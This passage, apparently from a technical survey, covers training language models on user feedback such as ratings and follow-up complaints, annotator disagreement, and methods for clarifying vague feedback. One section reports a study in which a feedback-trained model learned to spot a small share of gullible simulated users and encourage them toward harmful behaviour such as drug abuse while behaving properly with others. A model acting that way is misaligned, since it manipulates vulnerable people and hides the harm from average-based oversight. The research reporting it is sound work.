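| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The models trained on hearts learned to say goodbye. One answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both also ended about half as many replies with a question. A reward that discourages questions is a poor fit for a model that should ask when a request is unclear, though many of the lost questions may have been stock offers of further help.

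The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chat model, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts users gave. But hearts were an incomplete measure of what users needed.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. In a therapy setting, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. The researchers had written hints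 of gullibility into these users' descriptions, which probably made them easier to spot than real vulnerable people would be. Still, an A/B test that measures only average satisfaction would barely detect a problem confined to 2% of users, and might even count it as an improvement.

### Finding the feedback in a conversation

Follow-up messages carry more information than rating buttons, but a program first has to find the feedback in them. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, and 34 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access. More than half of the messages late in these conversations contained feedback. The share in typical conversations is probably lower, because an earlier study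 had chosen the LMSYS conversations for containing feedback.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to find the same feedback. On three-turn excerpts, it correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 81.1% of the time. On whole conversations, its accuracy fell to 41.6%. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Its reported accuracy at choosing among six labels was higher, at 49.0%. Merging the six labels into two can't make the task harder, so the researchers presumably scored the two tasks on different sets of messages. People do much better, with two annotators reaching a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback. If the 61% rate carried over to a training set of 20,000 flagged messages, nearly 8,000 of them would contain no feedback.

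How much feedback a study finds depends heavily on how it detects feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model on WildChat and classed 17% of follow-up messages as negative. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that in 26.5% of all user messages in the same collection, or about 36% of follow-ups, users retried a request and included some feedback. Both studies classed between 1% and 2% of follow-ups as clear praise.

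Praise is also a less reliable sign of a good answer than it seems. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both the LMSYS and WildChat data. When they read the conversations, they saw that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. In the LMSYS data, many of the praised answers were responses to jailbreaks, and users were praising the model to encourage it to continue. In the WildChat data, however, the requests that led to praise were, on average, better written than random ones. Complaints seem less affected by this problem, since refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common among criticised answers than among others.

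Even a few complaints about refusals can damage a reward model, however. Peng and colleagues built one from about 186,000 user reactions. They found 572 negative reactions, about 0.3% of the total, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and they corrected those labels. The resulting 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of test pairs where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without the correction. On harmless requests, where answering was right, the correction lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%. The exact size of the effect on justified refusals is uncertain, because leaving out both this correction and another cleaning step gave 39.7%, which is better than the result of leaving out the correction alone.

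### Training on complaints

The simplest way to train on follow-up messages is to reward the answers that users praised and penalise those they criticised. Liu and colleagues did this with KTO on two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions written by researchers, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers as an LLM judge, in place of a human rater.

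The results were mixed. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed from 6.09, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data. Mistral started much lower, and its MT-Bench score rose with both datasets. Its WildBench score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the WildChat data but stayed at about −19 with the LMSYS data.

Liu and colleagues then tried to use the content of the complaints. They gave GPT-4o-mini each request, the criticised answer and the complaint, and had it write a new answer. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the small models to give this new answer to the original request. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o-mini answer the same requests without the old answer or the complaint, and answer random requests.

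| Model and data | MT-Bench: fresh, random requests | MT-Bench: fresh, criticised requests | MT-Bench: rewritten with feedback | WildBench: fresh, random requests | WildBench: fresh, criticised requests | WildBench: rewritten with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
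| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on answers rewritten with the feedback gave the best MT-Bench score in three of the four cases but the worst WildBench score in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before this training. The largest gap was for Mistral with the WildChat data, which scored 31.8 on WildBench, compared with 56.2 after training on fresh answers to random requests. Moving from random to criticised requests accounts for 4.5 points of that gap. The other 19.9 points appeared when GPT-4o-mini was given the complaint and rewrote the old answer.

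One likely reason is that the rewritten answers respond to demands that weren't in the original request. In the lease example, the rewritten answer would be a half-page summary with a cover email, and the model would be trained to give that answer to a bare request for a summary. The rewriter acted on the whole message, without the sorting that Li and colleagues suggest. Liu and colleagues suggest that such training may make a model follow instructions less closely, which would hurt more on WildBench's detailed requests. In a separate comparison that fits this explanation, a reward model given the complaint scored the rewritten answer higher than the fresh one in 48% of LMSYS pairs and 44% of WildChat pairs. When given only the original request, it did so in 19% and 9%.

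The comparison has a weakness, though, because the rewriter saw both the old answer and the complaint, while the writer of fresh answers saw neither. The old answers came from weaker models, and a rewrite can keep a poor structure or an error that nobody complained about. Some of the 19.9 points may therefore come from starting with a bad draft.

### Repairs that LLM judges overlook

In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that feedback does help and that the usual evaluations fail to show it. To test this on answers with known faults, they had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each of 500 answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics. Gemini swapped cause and effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. For example, it might remove the condition from a database command so that it deletes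 every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote a short complaint that a user might send about each answer. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 64 altered answers and confirmed that 92.2% were wrong.

Two models then revised the 2,000 damaged answers, once with the complaint and once without it. Both revisions started from the same damaged answer, which avoids the weakness in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, it picked the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault and the other did not.

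| Reviser and data | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback | Judge preferred the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

The paper's detailed table lists somewhat different rates for Qwen3-8B on planted errors (49.2% without feedback and 80.8% with it), but the gap is still over 30 points.

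The judge could detect the planted errors when the answers were otherwise identical. Given an original answer and its damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It did worse when the two answers also differed in wording and layout. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and the judge appears to have favored those changes. The judge may also miss some of the same errors as the model making the revisions. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired one in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error without the complaint, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint itself.

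The repair rates are weaker evidence than the judging results. The model that planted each error also wrote the complaint, so the complaint stated the correct fix, and the checker used the same text to decide whether the repair had worked. This setup very likely raised the repair rate. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, the repair rate rose less, by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

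The results on real complaints are weaker still. For these, a "repair" only means that the revision did what the user asked, and the user may have been mistaken. The checker agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). If the checker often misidentified the revision that fixed the problem, the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other one. The researchers couldn't settle this with human comparisons because their annotators found the answers too long and specialised to compare reliably.

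The study also involved no training. The models only revised answers after seeing the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the same pattern to hold in training, but a model can use a correction well in one conversation and still learn the wrong general lesson when trained on it.

### What would decide between the two studies

Together, the two studies make a good case that when a user complains about an answer, the model usually changes it in the direction the user asked for, and that evaluators who can't see the complaint often give the model no credit for the change. This weakens one part of Liu and colleagues' evidence, the reward model's low preference for rewritten answers when given only the original request.

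Judge bias is a weaker explanation for the WildBench losses of models trained on the rewritten answers. The same judge, with the same instructions, scored MT-Bench, where training on these answers mostly helped. A general bias against such answers should have lowered both scores. Liu and colleagues also rescored the Vicuna models trained on WildChat data using WildBench's own judging instructions, and training on the rewritten answers still gave the lowest scores. The bias could be stronger on WildBench if judges make more mistakes on harder tasks, but neither study tests this.

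A training experiment could. It would start with criticised answers, keep only the complaints that apply to anyone making the same request, and train copies of one model on four kinds of new answer:

- a fresh answer
- a revision of the old answer, written without the complaint
- a revision written with the complaint
- a revision written with a complaint from an unrelated conversation

The revisions all start from the same draft, so any difference between them must come from the complaint. The unrelated complaint shows how much of any gain comes from telling the model to try harder. Each trained model would answer new requests that tend to provoke the same mistakes, and a program, or people with a reference solution, would count the mistakes. If the model trained with real complaints makes fewer mistakes but LLM judges rate it no higher, Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right that the judges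 are at fault. If it makes as many, the training failed to teach the model what the complaints contained.

### Training runs that come close

Jin and colleagues ran a similar comparison at Meta. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its own criticised answers using the user's feedback, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites to the originals. In a control run, the model wrote its new answers from scratch, without the feedback. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking the user's past conversations into account. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons, the control 46.3% and the model trained with feedback 52.0%. Training without feedback therefore raised the win rate by 13.8 points, and using feedback added another 5.7.

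On AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, the model trained with feedback beat the control by 7.5 points, but by only 0.5 after a correction for answer length. Most of its advantage there seems to have come from longer answers. In a study with ten human raters, the model won 72.6% of comparisons, but these were against the untrained model, not the control, so the study doesn't show what the feedback contributed. The control has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' comparison, since it was given neither the complaint nor the old answer.

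Two differences may explain why Jin and colleagues saw gains where Liu and colleagues saw losses. First, Jin and colleagues gave the model a summary of each user's preferences during training, which included some of the information that justified tailoring an answer to that user. Second, they used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original. Without this and other quality filters, the gain on the user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. If reward models overlook repairs as LLM judges do, the filter probably also discards some good rewrites.

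*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that better isolates the effect of feedback. The same model wrote both answers in each DPO pair. It wrote the preferred answer after reading the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, and the rejected answer without seeing either. After two rounds of training on about 11,000 criticised conversations, the WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 46.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 51.4 for a 14-billion-parameter model. A smaller run on about 4,000 conversations produced slight gains. These results lend some support to Liu and colleagues' result, although an LLM judge again scored the answers.

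Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the informed answer as the preferred one but using the reply that the user criticised as the rejected one, which raised the scores to 51.7 and 58.3. The complaints may explain only part of this gain. The criticised replies came from older ChatGPT models, and a newer model might improve by learning to avoid such replies even if nobody had complained. Using uncriticised replies as the rejected answers instead would test this. Wang and colleagues also tried using praised replies as the preferred answers, which lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9 after two rounds.

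Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing new answers altogether. For each token of the logged answer they compare two probabilities: p<sub>i</sub>, which the model gives to the token when it has seen only the conversation so far, and q<sub>i</sub>, which it gives once it has also read the user's next message:

$$A_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

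Training makes a token more likely if A<sub>i</sub> is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model gives "one" in "one month" a probability of 60%, but 5% after reading that the notice period is two months. Then A<sub>i</sub> is ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes that word less likely while leaving most of the summary alone. In the examples the researchers examined, A<sub>i</sub> was close to zero when the next message was unrelated.

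An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved slightly on two benchmarks after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for their feedback. Its score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge with fixed correct answers. Neither score depends on an LLM judge. With randomly chosen conversations, the IFEval gain halved and the MMLU-Pro gain disappeared. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the answers in the logs cut a smaller Qwen3 model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because many of those answers came from older models and had displeased the users who received them.

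Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model into unsafe behaviour. If a user objects to a justified refusal, training makes the words of that refusal less likely, just as it makes a wrong notice period less likely when a tenant points out the error.

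## Measuring how unclear the feedback is and collecting clearer feedback

A trainer can catch many of these problems by auditing the feedback before training on it. The trainer takes a sample, has several people label each item, measures how much they agree, sorts the disagreements by cause, and decides what to do about each.

### Sampling, labelling and measuring agreement

The sample should be random and drawn from all the feedback. A sample of only the messages that a program flagged as complaints would leave out any complaints the program missed. If 30% of items are unclear, a sample of 200 gives an estimate of that share to within about six percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 to within about three. Each item should keep its context. Anyone labelling the lease reply, for instance, needs to see both the lease and the first summary.

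Two or more people then label every item without seeing each other's answers. They should be free to answer "tie" or "can't tell", because a forced guess looks the same in the data as a real preference. The trainer should store each label separately, with a code for the person who gave it.

Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 follow-up messages and mark whether they contain feedback:

| | Ben: feedback | Ben: none | Total |
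|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: feedback | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Ana: none | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 messages, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If they had answered at random, at the same rates, both would have said "feedback" 10.5% of the time (0.35 × 0.30) and "none" 45.5% of the time (0.65 × 0.70), which makes 56%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

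$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.66$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters most when one answer is rare. If Ana and Ben had both found feedback in one message and both found none in 84, with only Ana finding it in seven and only Ben in eight, they would still agree 85% of the time, but kappa would be 0.04.

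For ordered labels such as "much better", "slightly better" and "tie", a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring labels as smaller than a reversed preference. The common quadratic version squares the number of steps between two labels, so a disagreement between opposite ends of a five-point scale counts 16 times as much as one between neighbouring labels. Krippendorff's alpha extends this weighting to any number of annotators. None of these measures shows why people disagree.

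### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed study of the causes in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained each annotator's labels for two collections of comparisons, mostly on requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

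The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. By this measure 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, each answer had someone who strongly preferred it. They then read samples of disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
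|---|---|---|
| Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
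| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%. In one pair, the user had asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer described the server's merits and the other displayed a command prompt. Both fit the request, so an annotator's choice depends on how they read it. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both collections, so the lease user's "too long" is a typical point of dispute.

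Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differing preferences rather than mistakes. The evidence is good but indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs. When two answers differ in length, for example, annotators can still disagree because one annotator was in a hurry, not because they prefer different lengths. The samples were also small. The researchers developed the categories on 100 disputed pairs from each collection, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each to test the scheme. They agreed moderately well on the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6). With samples of this size, an estimated share of 20% could be off by about ten percentage points.

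### Why majority voting hides the problem

A majority vote records a 3–2 split in the same way as a unanimous choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. With one label per pair, 60% of the labels favour A. If a developer takes the majority of five people, A wins 68% of the time, and with 25 people it wins 85% of the time. Adding more voters therefore makes the data look more unanimous, even though people's views haven't changed. The dataset keeps only one label per pair, so anyone who audits it later cannot study the disagreement. The original public version of HelpSteer2 also left out the examples with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them.

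Reward models trained on annotators' combined scores rate the two answers in a disputed pair almost as far apart as those in an agreed pair. On HelpSteer2, the gap for one such model was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two scores predicts disagreement between annotators. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair is assigned more uncertainty than a randomly chosen agreed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels achieved 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label gave 0.44 and 0.49, so keeping the minority's labels didn't help by itself. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a mild preference and a sharp split only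 through the gap between two scores. Models that also predict how widely people's scores will vary did better, achieving between 0.55 and 0.65. Their predictions could help a trainer choose which pairs to show to more annotators, but they aren't accurate enough to replace those annotators.

An LLM judge can't replace a second annotator either, because its verdicts don't reliably show where people disagree. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs that people agreed on and 73.8% of those they disagreed on. It also tended to give lower scores to clarifying questions. On a set of deliberately underspecified requests, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. A developer who relies on such a judge may conclude that a model should not ask clarifying questions, even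 when people disagree about what the request means.

### What to discard, keep or ask about

Each cause calls for a different test and a different remedy:

| Cause | How to test for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Show the same person the pair again and see whether they contradict themselves | Discard the label and collect another |
| Missing evidence | Show annotators the lease and see whether their choices change | Discard the old labels and use the new ones |
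| Taste | Check whether each person makes the same choice again | Keep the whole spread of labels |
| Ambiguous request | Have annotators write down how they read it | Ask the user, or keep separate labels for each reading |
| Ambiguous reaction | Have annotators write down what change the user wanted | Ask whoever gave the feedback |
| Refusals | Check whether annotators disagree about what the model should be allowed to do | Set a written policy and relabel to match it |

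Discarding every disputed item in MultiPref would remove 39% of the pairs. The remaining pairs would rarely involve an unclear request or a matter of taste, so a reward model trained on them would have little basis for scoring responses when users raise such cases.

Researchers need to measure how unclear written complaints are, just as they do for comparisons. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of 1,000 follow-up messages from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Removing new tasks, confirmations, automatic records and the like left 331 messages that corrected or clarified something. Of these, 195 stated a requirement, such as how to present the work or when to count it as finished, and 178 pointed out a problem. Only 43 did both, so in about three-quarters of the messages that pointed out a problem (135 of 178),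 the user didn't say what they wanted instead.

Not all of these 135 messages are ambiguous. A user who reports that a button does nothing probably wants it to work, and the agent can often tell what to fix from its last change. A language model helped label the messages, and the researchers reviewed the ambiguous and long ones, as well as some random ones. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how often a trainer would have to infer what the user wanted.

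### Why users give vague feedback

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Many found it hard to put the problem into words. One knew what they wanted but said, "I don't have the right adjectives." Others had learned that explaining rarely helped, because the model apologised and repeated its answer, or lost track of the goal. They found it quicker to resend the request, start a new chat or fix the text themselves. Some less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback. Checking whether the model had acted on a comment also took effort, which made careful comments less worthwhile.

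The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that added controls without changing the underlying model. Users could highlight a passage and attach a comment, undo a step, reuse common instructions with one click, and compare two versions side by side. They could also get advice on a message before sending it or ask the model to explain how it had understood them. In a separate panel called the Feedback Huddle, the model asked short questions until the user had turned a vague reaction into a usable instruction. For example, the lease user could open the panel after thinking "too long", and the model might ask which clauses the tenant could do without.

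Twenty people completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT. The tasks drew on their own experiences, so the model couldn't do well without their help.

| Average per person | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback messages that gave something specific to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback messages that were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
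| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clear wording was not statistically significant (p = 0.46), and people still sent messages such as "Need one more version". This suggests that the controls helped users point to a problem more than explain it. A comment attached to a highlighted sentence is almost automatically specific, even if it only says "awkward". Giving the extra detail also took work, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. They rated their productivity and the finished text about the same with either interface.

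Every participant had all the controls at once, so the study can't show which ones helped. Highlighting seems the safest to copy, since several participants singled it out and it shows a trainer which part of the answer the user disliked. Sharma and colleagues didn't train a model on the richer feedback, so it's unknown whether doing so would produce a better one.

### Choosing comparisons that people can answer

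Labelling projects can avoid some unclear feedback by choosing more carefully which pairs to show people. A common strategy is to pick the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, since those labels should improve the models most. But people often can't tell which option in these pairs is better. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to predict which pairs people can judge. The paper tests it on simulated robots, where a labeller watches two clips of about 1.5 seconds and picks the better one or skips the pair.

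The method starts with labels on a random batch of pairs. It trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each clip into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that the distance between two embeddings reflects how easily people can tell the clips apart. If z<sub>0</sub> and z<sub>1</sub> are the embeddings of a pair and d is the distance between them, part of the training minimises

$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\big[d(z_0,z_1)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\big[d(z_0,z_1)\big]$$

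This pushes answered pairs apart and pulls skipped pairs together. But it ignores which clip won, so it can squeeze all the skipped clips into one point. With few labels, it can also fit accidents of those particular pairs. Mu and colleagues therefore add a term that takes two answered pairs at a time, with winners z<sub>+</sub> and z′<sub>+</sub> and losers z<sub>−</sub> and z′<sub>−</sub>:

$$L_{\text{quad}} = \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_+,z'_+) + d(z_-,z'_-) - d(z_+,z'_-) - d(z'_+,z_-)\big]$$

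Minimising it moves winners towards other winners and losers towards other losers, and away from each other.

The method chooses new pairs based on how often people answered earlier pairs at each distance. It computes two weights for each distance. The first is the answered share minus the skipped share, with negative values set to zero. The second is the answered share divided by the skipped share. The method scales each set of weights to add up to one, then averages the two sets. For example, if people answered 80% of pairs that were far apart and 40% of pairs that were close together, the first weights are 0.6 and 0, and the second are 4 and 0.67. After scaling and averaging, a distant pair is 13 times as likely to be kept as a close one. From the pairs it keeps, the method picks those on which the reward models disagree most.

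Tests of CLARIFY used a programmed labeler that skipped any pair whose true scores were close. On a task in which a robot arm turns a dial, the labeler could answer 76% of the pairs CLARIFY chose, compared with 32% of those chosen by disagreement alone. The trained robot succeeded in 77.5% of attempts with CLARIFY's pairs and 57.3% with the others. Choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear lowered success to 61.3%, probably because those pairs were too similar. Labelers should therefore be given a varied set of answerable questions rather than only the easiest ones.

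The evidence from people is more limited, and the labelers were the researchers themselves. In three runs of 100 labels each on a walking task, they answered 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and 53% of those chosen by disagreement. Their answers matched the true scores 87% of the time for CLARIFY's pairs and 67% for the others. The share of skipped pairs was about a fifth lower with CLARIFY, while Mu and colleagues report a 20–40% reduction in unclear feedback in their plain-language summary of *CLARIFY*.

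If CLARIFY were applied to language models, labelers without the original lease would skip a pair of lease summaries that differ only in the notice period, because the two look almost identical. The method would learn to avoid such pairs, although they are the ones that could train a reward model to account for the notice period. CLARIFY also can't prevent disputes over taste, since people may find a pair easy to judge and still choose differently.

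### Asking what a subjective word means

Words such as "clear", "original" and "too long" can be interpreted in many ways. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call a description soft if it has several valid interpretations, and they measure softness to decide when to ask for clarification. In their first study, 62 people interpreted and rated descriptions of school essays. Descriptions that people rated as softer tended to receive a larger number of distinct interpretations, with a correlation of 0.73. Two coders usually found similar numbers of interpretations for a description but often disagreed about which responses shared the same one.

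To estimate softness automatically, a language model writes ten ways to check whether an essay fits the description. An encoder turns each one into an embedding, and a formula called the Vendi score measures how varied they are:

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The λ<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the readings, divided by ten. Ten identical readings give a score of 1, and ten unrelated ones give 10. If five readings are about counting paragraphs, the other five are about finding a thesis statement, and the two groups have nothing in common, the score is 2. Rescaled to 0–100, these scores had a correlation of 0.74 with people's ratings.

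The researchers used the score in AttriFy, a system that turns a description into a small program for scoring essays. If the score is 65 or above, AttriFy asks a question before writing any program. If it is between 30 and 65, AttriFy proposes a program and then asks a question. If it is 30 or below, AttriFy proposes a program and invites the user to move on. For example, "take a clear stance" might score 58, so the system could propose a program that looks for a thesis in the opening paragraph, then ask whether the writer must hold the same position throughout.

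Thirty-two people tried both AttriFy and an ordinary chat interface that could write the same kind of program. Their ratings of how well they could express what they meant did not differ significantly between the two. With AttriFy, they generated programs less often (5.2 times per session, compared with 8.7) and accepted fewer near-duplicates. But their answers raised the softness score almost as often as they lowered it. Someone explaining "strong reasoning" may add demands for credible sources and for linking the evidence together, which also need interpreting. One participant said that the repeated questions exposed the system's "fundamental absence of taste". The programs were also crude. Fixed word lists were the basis for 63% of them, and 38% of all the programs gave a score of zero to more than half the essays.

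The score therefore seems more useful for spotting a vague word than for deciding when the user has explained it well enough. A labelling project could use the score to check its instructions before hiring anyone. If the instruction "prefer the clearer answer" produces ten unrelated interpretations, it needs rewriting.

### Questions about the feedback itself

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu) directly tests asking people about feedback they have already given. In one example, a person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The person always keeps the cup upright, but the arm passes a laptop at many different distances. The demonstrations alone can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

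For each feature of the task, the researchers' method compares the variance across demonstrations with the variance in simulated runs that either pursue or ignore that feature. It then picks the set of features that the person most probably neglected. The robot tells the person that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When learning from the new demonstrations, the method gives extra weight to the feature it asked about.

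Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about improved a normalised measure of performance by 0.021. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. When the researchers applied the extra weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed a question lowered performance too. Much of the benefit thus came from knowing what the person was attending to, which the trainer knew only because the robot had asked. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test how well people do when the question is mistaken.

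The same approach could work for text. If a user edits twenty lease summaries and always corrects the notice period but leaves some summaries long and others short, a trainer could ask whether they care about length. But there is very little evidence from language models. CLARIFY and the work by Merker and colleagues concern robots, and *Let Me Clarify* builds on research into recommendation systems and scores student essays. In far more studies, language models ask users about their requests than about their feedback. The Feedback Huddle is a rare exception, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only as part of a larger set of controls, and users had to open it themselves.

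A labelling project would be a good place to start asking people for their reasons, because it would take little extra work. In MultiPref, annotators strongly disagreed on 11% of about 10,000 pairs. Asking all four annotators of each such pair to explain their choice would add about 4,400 short questions to the 40,000 labels already collected.

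## Inferring what a message asks for and how widely it applies

Most follow-up messages come from users whom a trainer can no longer question, so the trainer has to infer what they wanted. The standard formal approach treats a message u as evidence about a hidden reward, described by a set of numbers w, and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid u) \propto P(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the trainer's belief about the reward w before the message u arrives, and P(u | w) is the probability that a person with reward w would write u. Most of the difficulty is in P(u | w), because it requires a theory of how people choose their words.

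### Messages as evidence about a reward

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied a game in which a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes. A teacher knows what each shape is worth and sends the learner messages after each round. The researchers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features such as colour and shape, where w holds the weights. A program scores the tone of a message as a number ζ, negative for criticism and positive for praise, and works out which features the message is about, written as a vector f. The model then treats the tone as the total weight of those features plus random error:

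$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

What a message is about depends on its form. "Good job" is about whatever the learner has just done. "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner, and "Yellow is bad" is about only yellow things.

If the belief before the message is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the belief afterwards is normal too, and its mean is

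$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{\Sigma f\,(\zeta - f^\top \mu)}{f^\top \Sigma f + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the lease summary's full-page length and its wrong notice period are the two features that might bother the user. Sumers and colleagues start every weight at 0 with a variance of 25 and set σ² to 0.5. The user first writes "not good", which scores −10 and applies equally to both features, so f = (½, ½). The user then adds "too long", which scores −16 and applies only to length.

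| | Weight on length | Weight on wrong notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 0 ± 5 | 0 ± 5 |
| After "not good" | −9.6 ± 3.6 | −9.6 ± 3.6 |
| After "too long" | −15.8 ± 0.7 | −3.9 ± 1.5 |

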